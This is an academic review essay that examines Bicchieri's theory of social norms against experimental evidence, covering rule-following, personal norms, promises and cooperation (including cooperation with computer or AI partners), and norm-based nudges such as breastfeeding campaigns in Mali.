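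The researchers tested part of this in 2018 by cancelling a $1 donation to the Red Cross if a participant went through the light. The share who waited rose from 55 to 61 per cent, and the share who complied at every level rose from about 26 to 39 per cent. Some of these people presumably cared about the charity and would have waited even without a stated rule.

The researchers then added a punishment for going through the light, the loss of everything the participant had earned in the task. A 10 per cent chance of punishment made almost no difference, as expected if people care about money, since going through the light still earned 77 cents on average. With a 90 per cent chance, the average fell to 9 cents, and 78 per cent of participants waited. The share who complied at every level was now 57 per cent. Much of this group had a selfish reason to wait whatever others did, just as people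 have their own reasons to wear coats in winter. Complying at every level therefore indicates respect for rules only when researchers have removed other reasons to comply.

Gächter and colleagues may not have removed all of them even in the basic task, because an experimenter had stated the rule. They accept that people were responding to a demand from the experimenter, but argue that this is what they wanted to study, since rules by their nature demand something. That argument is reasonable for laws and orders but less so for social norms, which usually emerge among the people who follow them. The researchers leave rules of that sort to future work.

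It is also harder to tell who follows the rule unconditionally because some participants may have wanted to do what the experimenter asked. The five situations differed in what other Mechanical Turk workers did and thought. A participant might not have cared about those workers but still have wanted to do as the experimenter asked. Her reference network for this rule would then contain only the experimenter, whose wishes were the same in every situation. She would comply in all five, so she would look unconditional, but she might stop if the experimenter told her he didn't mind whether she waited.

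### Watching six people break the rule

People's answers about imaginary situations may differ from what they do when they see others break a rule. In another experiment, participants first did the task alone. In the second round, they saw up to six other circles that replayed earlier participants' movements. The researchers chose how many of them waited at the light and how many went through it.

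Of the participants who did the second round alone, 77 per cent waited at the light. Seeing only people who waited raised this share slightly, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Seeing just one person in a group of two or more go through the light lowered it by about eight percentage points. When all six others went through, 55 per cent still waited.

The 55 per cent figure probably overstates the share of people who follow the rule whatever others do, because six strangers are a small sample of the people who might do the task. Suppose a participant at first thinks that 60 per cent wait, and is as confident of this as if she had watched ten people and seen six of them wait. After watching six others go through the light, she has in effect seen 6 out of 16 wait, or 38 per cent. If she waits whenever she thinks at least a third of others do, she still waits. The earlier figure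 of 28.5 per cent, for people who imagined that at most a fifth of others complied, is probably closer to the share who would wait when almost nobody else did.

The fall in compliance from 77 to 55 per cent supports Bicchieri more strongly than the remaining 55 per cent counts against her. In a public goods game, a player who sees others defect has two reasons to stop contributing. She learns that others aren't following the norm and that she'll get less in return for her money. At the traffic light, others' conduct led many participants to break the rule even though it changed only what they believed about others. Waiting cost them the same 50 cents whether six people waited or none did.

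Seeing others go through the light may have reassured participants that nothing would happen to people who did so, but it may also have changed what they thought others approved of. The researchers asked 490 new participants and found that watching people break the rule made breaking it seem less inappropriate, although waiting seemed as appropriate as before. The experiment therefore shows that other people's conduct matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of empirical expectations from that of normative ones.

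### Acting on one's own standards

Some people may follow a rule whatever others think because they believe in it. Participants are unlikely to have had strong convictions about a circle on a screen, but many people have them about sharing money. In *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, Bašić and Verrina (2020) measured how much such convictions matter. Their term "personal norm" means roughly what Bicchieri calls a personal normative belief.

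Working online, participants first rated every possible action in four games, including the dictator game and the ultimatum game, once according to their own opinion and once according to society's. About four weeks later, they came to a laboratory and played the games, which they hadn't known they would do. The delay made it less likely that they would choose actions just to be consistent with their earlier ratings.

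Bašić and Verrina assume that people weigh the money they get, how far an action fits society's view and how far it fits their own. Suppose a dictator can keep $10 or split it equally, so that splitting costs her $5. She believes that society disapproves of keeping it all, and avoiding that disapproval is worth $2 to her. She also disapproves of it herself, and acting on her own view is worth $4. Together these are worth $6, which is more than the $5 she gives up, so she splits the money. If she found out that society didn't mind, she would keep it. But if acting on her own view were worth $6, she would split the money whatever society thought.

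In all four games, participants' own ratings helped to predict what they did, even after Bašić and Verrina accounted for the money and for society's view. Society's view also helped. When the researchers let others see participants' choices, society's view gained influence in two of the games and when the four were analysed together, but personal norms mattered as much as before. Personal norms still predicted behaviour when even the experimenters couldn't connect choices with names.

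This is hard to reconcile with the older studies that Bicchieri cites against Parsons, in which personal normative beliefs did not predict behaviour. The results may differ partly because Bašić and Verrina asked people about the same actions they would later choose between. Bicchieri has conceded that such specific questions predict behaviour better.

A personal norm can also be conditional, however. A woman may personally believe that people ought to share when others share. Bašić and Verrina deliberately left out beliefs about what others actually do, so their study can't show whether participants would have kept to their own standards after learning that nobody else did. They also didn't try to change anyone's personal norm, so something else about generous people could explain both their ratings and their choices. The results do show that a theory of behavior in these games needs to include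 people's own standards as well as their beliefs about other people's.

### A motive that comes with learning the rule

Kelly and Davis think that Bicchieri is wrong about how norms motivate people. They draw on research suggesting that humans evolved mental mechanisms for picking up the norms around them, much as children pick up a language. Children as young as three look for signs that a rule governs what they see and try to work out what it is. Adults and peers don't have to teach them every rule explicitly.

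A person can know about a rule without having acquired it in this sense. A tourist may learn that people in a certain town take off their shoes indoors, and do the same only to avoid a scolding. On Kelly and Davis's account, someone who grew up there and acquired the norm takes off her shoes because it is the right thing to do, and also feels an urge to criticise people who don't. The norm is social because she learned it from other people, but her reasons for following it needn't involve them.

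They therefore object to Bicchieri's treatment of moral rules. On their reading, she takes intrinsic motivation to be what distinguishes moral rules from other norms, but they think it belongs to norms of every kind, including those of etiquette, religion and language. They accept that her theory accurately describes an important group of norms, but deny that this group includes all social norms or the most interesting ones.

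This objection confuses two questions. The first is whether a person follows a norm for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding gossip. The second is whether she would keep following it if others stopped. Kelly and Davis recognise the difference when they write that "intrinsic motivation is not unconditional compliance". Yet they describe Bicchieri's conditional followers as people with instrumental motives, which leaves out people who comply because they think others have a legitimate claim on them. Such a person may clear the ditch in secret, with nothing to gain, and still stop when she learns that her neighbours no longer clear it.

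The two theories can be combined for someone like her, but they differ about a villager who finds herself alone at the ditch. Kelly and Davis hold that an acquired norm motivates people independently of social reasons, although a stronger motive can override it. If so, the villager should still feel some pull to dig. On Bicchieri's account, a conditional follower in her position no longer prefers to dig at all.

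In the traffic-light task, the fifth of participants who complied at every level fit Kelly and Davis's picture, while the three in ten with a threshold fit Bicchieri's. Kelly and Davis could reply that people with a threshold feel the same pull to follow the rule as everyone else but also want to do what others do. It is less clear what norm the participants had acquired, since they had only just read the rule. They may already have had a general norm of following instructions, which most people learn at home and at school.

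Nichols (2010), in *Emotions, norms, and the genealogy of fairness*, raises a similar objection based on games about dividing money. He agrees with Bicchieri that we need norms, including a norm of equal division, to explain how people behave in these games. But he thinks at least some people want to follow these norms even when they don't expect others to.

In Bicchieri's theory, a norm of equal division persists because people expect it of one another, and their expectations help to bring it about. If some people divide equally without any such expectation, Nichols needs another explanation for why the norm has lasted so well. He suggests that envy could make equal shares emotionally appealing. He also suggests that people would naturally take an unequal share as a threat to their status, which could lead them to treat equal division as a moral matter.

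In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri takes nearly the opposite view of fairness. She writes that fairness norms have nothing inherently good about them beyond their role in regulating how a society distributes goods. She contrasts them with the rules against killing and incest, which she thinks may have an evolutionary origin because people find the idea of breaking them so repugnant. If Nichols's suggestion is right, the contrast is smaller, because equal division has an emotional basis too.

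But while envy easily explains why someone would reject a greedy proposer's offer, it's harder to see why it would lead an anonymous dictator to give money to a recipient who can't object. The dictator might have come to see equal division as a moral rule, as Nichols suggests, but then her moral belief explains her gift, and envy explains only how the rule spread.

### Bicchieri's answer

Bicchieri responded to Nichols in 2010 by discussing how social norms relate to personal ones. Her 2006 definition already lets her accept much of what he says, because the same rule can be a personal norm for a dictator who would split the money whatever others did and a social norm for one who would split it only if others did. Her account therefore allows for the unconditional followers Nichols describes. They disagree about how many such people there are, which a definition can't settle.

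In 2014 Bicchieri offered a second answer, about what it means to internalise a norm. She accepts Parsons's idea of internalisation only for moral rules.

She proposes a more modest kind of internalisation for other norms. People learn over many encounters which situations call for which behaviour. They learn to return favours but not bribes, and to share equally but make allowance for need. In familiar situations they apply the rule without thinking, as a *default rule*, until complying clearly becomes too burdensome. In her view, internalising a norm in this way spares people some thought but doesn't commit them to following it in all circumstances.

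The traffic-light task supports part of this. More people waited when they started the task right after the instructions than when they first answered questions about what waiting would cost. Gächter and colleagues suggest that many people followed the rule by default and reconsidered once the questions drew their attention to the cost. So some of the people who seem to follow rules for their own sake may just not have thought about what it costs them.

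Thoughtlessness can't explain the rest, though. The people who chose in five imaginary situations had the exact payoffs in front of them, and about a fifth still gave up 50 cents every time. Bicchieri could say that 50 cents wasn't too costly for them. That may be true, but unless she says beforehand how much is too much, she could say the same about any amount people turned out to be willing to give up.

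Bicchieri's classification has no obvious place for these people either. Besides people who follow moral rules, she describes someone who brushes her teeth for hygiene, an altruist who cooperates for the other player's sake and a religious man who wears a skullcap as a sign of his compact with God. Someone who waits at a pointless light, knowing what it costs, seems to have no such reason, and it would be odd for her to think that going through harms anyone. She may think it wrong to ignore a reasonable instruction from someone who is paying her, in which case she is following a moral rule. If she waits only because that is the rule, Kelly and Davis describe her better than Bicchieri does.

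Bicchieri would predict that fewer people would wait if it cost $50, because she expects people to drop a default rule when it becomes expensive. Kelly and Davis would predict the same, because they expect other motives to override an acquired norm. Raising the price of waiting therefore wouldn't show which of them is right. They disagree about what people feel after they stop following the rule. In Bicchieri's example, a man surrounded by liars feels no guilt about lying back. If Kelly and Davis are right, he should still feel some reluctance to lie and some urge to condemn the people who lie to him.

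## How has the account been used to explain and promote cooperation?

If people follow norms by default, something in the situation has to bring the right norm to mind, and a few minutes of conversation often seems to be enough. The evidence comes from experiments on *social dilemmas*, which are Prisoner's Dilemmas for groups. According to Bicchieri, David Sally's 1995 review of experiments from 1958 to 1992 found that players cooperated 47.4 per cent of the time on average and that communication raised cooperation by 40 per cent. Talking helps even when people play once and choose anonymously, and could therefore promise to contribute and then keep the money.

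In *Covenants without Swords*, Bicchieri (2002) compared two explanations of why people cooperate more after talking to each other. One is that talking makes them feel they belong to a group. The other, which she prefers, is that talking brings a social norm to mind. She expanded the argument in a chapter of her 2006 book.

### Group feeling or promises?

John Orbell, Robyn Dawes and their colleagues defended the first explanation. They thought that people who see themselves as members of a group come to care more about its welfare than about their own. In a 1988 experiment, they randomly divided sets of 14 people into two groups of seven. Each player had $6 to keep or give away. If a player gave it away, six other people received $2 each. The researchers told some players that these six were the rest of their own group, and told others that they were members of the other group. Half of the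 groups discussed the choice for ten minutes. Just before the players decided, the researchers told some of them that the recipients had changed. The table shows how many players gave the money away.

| | Own group finally benefits | Other group finally benefits |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, at first expected own group to benefit | 37.5% | 30.4% |
| No discussion, at first expected other group to benefit | 44.6% | 19.6% |
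| Discussion, at first expected own group to benefit | 78.6% | 58.9% |
| Discussion, at first expected other group to benefit | 32.1% | 30.4% |

Players in a social dilemma gave twice as much after discussion when they had talked about helping their own group and their gifts went to that group. Orbell and Dawes argued that a norm of cooperation couldn't explain this, because someone who followed such a norm wouldn't care which group got the money. Bicchieri replies that norms are more specific. Players who discuss the dilemma make promises, which remind them of a norm of keeping promises. Each player then expects enough of the others to keep their word, and believes they think she should keep hers.

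Bicchieri's student Colleen Baker analysed recordings of the discussions. Players who thought their own group would benefit often promised to give. They didn't expect everyone to keep the promise, but some thought at least half would. If three of the other six gave, a player who gave away her $6 would get $6 back. Groups that thought the other group would benefit usually concluded that its members would keep their money, because they themselves would do so in that position.

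Bicchieri gives most weight to the 58.9 per cent who gave even after learning that the other group would benefit. Loyalty to their own group gave them no reason to do this. She suggests that a norm has some inertia, so people who have it in mind keep following it until something makes them reconsider. But giving fell by about 20 percentage points, so some players cared who got the money.

Another comparison in the table supports her better. When gifts ended up going to a player's own group, 78.6 per cent of players gave if they had discussed helping that group, but only 32.1 per cent gave if they had discussed helping the other group. Both sets of players had talked with their own group for ten minutes, so both should have been generous if talking were enough to create loyalty.

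The psychologists Bouas and Komorita tested the group-feeling explanation more directly in 1996. They had some groups of four discuss the dilemma and others discuss a rise in tuition fees, which mattered to them as students. They also measured how strongly players felt they belonged to the group.

| | No discussion | Discussed tuition fees | Discussed the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who cooperated | 13% | 17% | 81% |
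| Sense of belonging (nine-point scale) | 5.1 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Perceived agreement in the group (nine-point scale) | 2.25 | 5.45 | 6.65 |
| How many of the other three they expected to cooperate | 1.05 | 1.25 | 2.47 |

Discussing fees made players feel almost as close to one another as discussing the dilemma did, but it hardly changed how many cooperated. So a sense of belonging can't explain why discussing the dilemma increased cooperation. Bouas and Komorita thought that players cooperated because they saw that their group agreed. Bicchieri objects that people can agree that cooperation is best without committing themselves to it, and that expecting others to cooperate may tempt a player to keep her money. She thinks players cooperated because they had exchanged promises. But Bouas and Komorita didn't report how many players promised, so she can only suspect that many did.

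A second experiment by Orbell and colleagues did record promises. All 14 people talked together before the researchers split them into two groups. Each player could keep $5, give $2 to each of the six others in her group, or give $3 to each of the seven people in the other group. Giving to the other group produced the most money overall. In more than half of the groups, everyone promised to do this, and 84 per cent of their members did. In the remaining groups, only 58 per cent did. But the researchers didn't choose which groups would promise unanimously, so people who were already keen to cooperate may simply have promised more readily.

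The number of people who promised made no difference to cooperation unless everyone promised. Bicchieri explains this by saying that players have different thresholds for cooperating, so one may need everyone to promise and another only half. But if thresholds vary, each extra promise should meet someone's threshold, and cooperation should rise gradually. Her explanation works better if most players needed everyone to promise, or if there were too few groups for a gradual rise to show.

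Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2015), in *I Cannot Cheat on You after We Talk*, add evidence from a trust game. An investor could send up to $6 to another player, the experimenter tripled it, and the other player decided how much to return. Investors sent $2.63 on average without talking, $3.28 after an online chat limited to irrelevant topics, and $5.14 after an unrestricted chat. In the same three conditions, the second players returned an average of $1.92, $1.94 and $5.14. Everyone played the version without talking first, so practice may account for some of the increase, but it can't explain why the topic of the chat mattered.

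These findings are strong evidence against group feeling as the explanation for cooperation. They don't show whether people prefer to keep a promise only when they have both empirical and normative expectations, because promising may have changed much more than players' beliefs about one another.

### Whose promise is it?

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectations it creates. He had 192 students in Jena exchange messages in pairs, then chose one of each pair at random to be the dictator. Like the trustees in Rome, the dictator could either keep €14 or take €10 and roll a die that would probably pay the other student.

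Vanberg then gave half of the dictators a new partner without telling the partners. These dictators knew about the change and could read their new partner's earlier conversation. A dictator could therefore face someone who expected her to roll because of a promise somebody else had made.

Dictators who had promised to roll did so 73 per cent of the time when paired with the person they had promised. With a new partner, they rolled 54 per cent of the time if someone else had promised that partner a roll, and 52 per cent of the time if no one had. Dictators thought that partners who had been promised a roll expected one about equally strongly, whoever had made the promise, so the effect of their own promise didn't come from changing what they thought their partner predicted.

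Bicchieri can accept this, because her normative expectation isn't a prediction. A norm of promise-keeping applies to the person who made the promise, so a dictator with a new partner could reasonably think it didn't apply to her. But the result fits equally well with a personal rule of keeping one's word. *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation* reports that people feel bound by a promise whether or not the other person expects them to keep it, and that they also dislike disappointing expectations, especially ones their own promise created. To find out whether promise-keeping is conditional in Bicchieri's sense, an experimenter would have to convince some players that people in this game usually break their promises and that nobody minds.

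Vanberg's result also casts doubt on the idea that a norm of promise-keeping has inertia. His dictators didn't carry a promise over to a new partner, whereas many of Orbell's players still gave when the money went to strangers. These players may have felt they were still keeping their word to the people they had promised, who would know that the group had agreed to give.

### Cooperating with machines

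In 1996, Kiesler, Sproull and Waters had people play six rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or a computer. In the first round, the partner asked the player to propose what they should both do. With a human partner, 80 per cent of players proposed cooperating and 94 per cent of those kept their word. With a computer, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent. In the rounds without discussion, cooperation fell sharply with both kinds of partner.

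Bicchieri takes this as strong support for her view, since people kept promises even to a machine. However, judging by the figures, about 75 per cent of players proposed cooperation to a person and then cooperated, compared with about 37 per cent for a computer. The normative expectation is also hard to identify when the partner is a computer, because it has no opinion about what anyone ought to do. Players may have been thinking of what people in general expect, or following a habit.

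Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, analysed the choices of 236 people in a public goods game. Each group had three people and one computer program, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players divided 100 tokens between themselves and a common fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.5 and shared it equally. Depending on the group, the program always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

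Contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whichever label the program had. The estimated difference between the labels was about one token, and the researchers could rule out a difference much larger than four. The label also didn't significantly change how many people cooperated in a later Prisoner's Dilemma, which contributions they called appropriate, or what they expected of others. The median player thought the others had given 40.8 tokens and believed one ought to give 45.6.

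This is good evidence that one AI member needn't disrupt a mostly human group, but the test was mild. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the program had given, and its strategy made no significant difference. Each group also included two other people whose opinions a player could still care about. Mutzner and his colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and others in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Mutzner's team asked about players' expectations only after the game and didn't try to change them. Players gave more after others had given more, as Bicchieri would predict, but the researchers assumed that both empirical and normative expectations guide cooperation.

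### Does the word "rational" make people selfish?

Buchter, Mønsted and Lehmann (2020), in *Self-interested behaviour as a social norm*, used Bicchieri's definition to explain why people who have studied economics tend to cooperate less. About 800 people played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They thought they had a new partner each round, but they were playing a computer that chose at random. Before they began, one group learned that game theorists call it "rational" to defect, another learned that cooperating is "socially optimal", and a third learned neither term. Everyone had to show that they understood the payoffs.

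Among people who hadn't studied economics, those who learned the word "rational" cooperated less than those who learned no term, and those who learned "socially optimal" cooperated somewhat more. Economics students who learned no term defected about as often as the non-economists who learned "rational".

In a follow-up, 200 participants said before each round which move they expected from their partner and which move they thought their partner expected from them. In the first round, 88 per cent of those who answered "cooperate" to both questions cooperated, compared with 11 per cent of those who answered "defect" to both. The wording changed how many people expected cooperation, but it made little further difference among people with the same expectations. Buchter and her colleagues conclude that economic terms affect behaviour by leading people to follow different social norms.

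Buchter and her colleagues varied the wording at random, so we can be fairly confident that it changed both behaviour and expectations. But they didn't vary the expectations separately, so people who had decided to defect may have assumed that their partners would too. Buchter and her colleagues overlook this possibility when they argue that a change in preferences alone would have left choices unrelated to expectations.

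The second question is also a poor measure of a normative expectation because it measures what the partner predicts rather than what he thinks she ought to do. The experiment therefore supports the idea that wording changes what people expect others to do, but it assumes the conditional preference and provides little evidence about the normative half of that preference.

### Diagnosis before treatment

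Bicchieri advises anyone who wants to change a practice to find out first why people follow it. In *Nudging with Care*, Bicchieri and Dimant (2019) illustrate this with child marriage, which may be a different kind of practice in different places.

| Why parents marry their daughters early | Kind of practice | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| They think it protects girls from rape or helps them adjust to their husbands | Shared habit | Their beliefs about these risks and benefits |
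| They think it is right, whatever others do or think | Moral rule | Their moral convictions |
| They expect other families to do it | Descriptive norm | Their empirical expectations |
| They expect other families to do it and to think they should too | Social norm | Both expectations |

A campaign announcing that other families now marry their daughters later could work in the last two cases, but it would do little to persuade parents who fear that an unmarried daughter will be raped. A campaign also has to refer to people whose behaviour matters to its audience. When Bicchieri and her colleagues studied sanitation in India, they were surprised to find that people's reference network for decisions about toilets included family and close friends but not neighbours.

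A survey of beliefs can't show whether a preference is conditional, so researchers also have to find out what happens when expectations change. One method is to describe an imaginary person to respondents, vary what the people around her do and think, and ask what she will do.

### Breastfeeding in Mali

In *Examining norms and social expectations surrounding exclusive breastfeeding*, Bicchieri, Das and colleagues (2021) used this method in the Kayes and Sikasso regions of Mali. The World Health Organization recommends giving babies nothing but breast milk for their first six months. Nearly all mothers in Mali breastfeed, but few do so exclusively. In 2019, the researchers collected data from the mothers of 976 children under two and found that only 19 per cent of the children had been exclusively breastfed.

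To measure the empirical expectation, the researchers asked each mother how many out of ten mothers in her community breastfed exclusively. For the normative expectation, they asked how many out of ten people thought a mother shouldn't give decoctions (herbal drinks) to a baby under six months. Mothers who thought most others breastfed exclusively were 22 percentage points more likely to do it themselves, after the researchers adjusted for age, education, ethnicity, community and other factors. Mothers who thought most people disapproved of decoctions were 10 points more likely. The second figure may be too low, because someone who disapproves of herbal drinks may still see nothing wrong with giving a baby water.

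These are correlations, so the researchers also told each woman about Mariam, an imaginary new mother who had moved to another community a year earlier. They randomly varied whether the woman heard that "most" or "few" mothers there breastfed exclusively, and whether "most" or "few" people there believed a good mother should. Each woman then predicted what Mariam would do.

| | Few people think a good mother should | Most people think a good mother should |
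|---|---|---|
| Few mothers breastfeed exclusively | About 40% predict Mariam will | About 49% |
| Most mothers breastfeed exclusively | About 78% | About 80% |

Unlike most of the laboratory experiments, this one tested every combination of the two expectations. If exclusive breastfeeding were a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, predictions should have been high only when Mariam had both. Instead, the behaviour of other mothers was nearly enough by itself to make them high. The researchers therefore conclude that exclusive breastfeeding is mainly a descriptive norm. A strength of the method is that it doesn't guarantee a diagnosis of a social norm.

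This tests the conditional preference only indirectly, because it measures what women think someone else would do. Respondents could also have made their predictions without thinking that Mariam was influenced by other mothers. They could have assumed that whatever led most mothers to breastfeed exclusively would lead her to do it too. A story in which Mariam wrongly believes that most mothers breastfeed exclusively would rule this out.

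If mothers copy one another, as this diagnosis implies, a campaign that tells them how few babies get only breast milk could discourage those who now breastfeed exclusively. Mothers who overestimated the rate of exclusive breastfeeding were about 23 percentage points more likely to practise it than mothers who judged the rate correctly. The researchers suggest announcing instead that many mothers have started or intend to start soon, but this would have to be true. They left testing such messages to future work.

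### Norm nudges and how they fail

A *nudge* steers people towards a choice without banning the alternatives or changing their cost by much. Bicchieri and Dimant call it a *norm nudge* if it works by changing what people believe others do or approve of.

Some norm nudges have had sizeable effects. In a study by Hunt Allcott, American households that received letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' cut their use by as much as if the price had risen by 11 to 20 per cent. British doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics after a letter told them that they prescribed more than 80 per cent of other doctors in their area did. In one hotel study, guests reused their towels more often when they learned that most other guests did, whereas an appeal to protect the environment had no effect. More recent experiments by Deutchman and colleagues, in which people heard how common a behaviour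 was, had similar results.

The same mechanism can make a bad practice worse if a message condemning it reveals how common it is. Surveys have found that about 25 per cent of Indian teachers are absent from school on a given day. If officials tell teachers that they ought to turn up, the teachers may infer that many don't and feel freer to stay at home. Bicchieri and Dimant would instead tell them that three-quarters of teachers turn up. This is good advice when most people behave well, but it doesn't help against bribery where most people pay bribes. There, a campaign may do better to report truthfully that most people disapprove, although Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment suggests that disapproval has little effect while people can see everyone else paying.

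Telling people the average can lead those who are already doing better than average to do worse. In a study by Schultz and colleagues, households that used little electricity used more after learning what their neighbours used. Similar households whose letters also included a smiling face kept their use low. Since the face was a sign of others' approval, this is some evidence that normative information can matter when added to empirical information.

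People also interpret messages to suit themselves. Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger asked participants whether most people in an earlier study had lied about a die roll to earn more money. Of the participants who knew they would soon have the same opportunity, 63 per cent thought most people had lied, compared with 47 per cent of those who didn't know. More of those who knew also went on to lie. When the question was whether most people *approved* of lying, knowing about the opportunity made no difference. People seem to find it easier to persuade themselves that others misbehave than that others approve of it.

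This is a problem for nudge designers and for the theory. Bicchieri usually treats expectations as causes of behaviour, but here people adjusted their expectations to justify what they wanted to do. A vague message makes this easier. In another experiment, participants heard that "most" earlier players had returned at least half the money they received. When returning half was expensive and there was a small penalty for returning less, this message made people return less. Bicchieri and Dimant suspect that they told themselves the earlier players had faced a lower cost. Saying exactly whom a message describes should leave less room for such excuses.

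People who design norm nudges usually assume that people have a conditional preference. Researchers can test part of this assumption by sending letters that tell randomly chosen households what others do, then measuring whether their behaviour changes. But a household might save electricity because the letter shows that saving is possible, or because it enjoys beating the neighbours, and neither reason requires a norm.

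Bicchieri, Dimant, Gächter and Nosenzo tested how people respond to good and bad examples. Over 20 rounds, participants could give money to a charity or take money from it, and some could see what the others in their group did. Those who could see this copied people who took money but not people who gave it, so donations fell. Some participants also learned which members of their group had answered a question about a Philadelphia sports team as they had. Among these participants, only those in groups whose members had all given the same answer copied generous people too, and their donations stayed close to where they had started.
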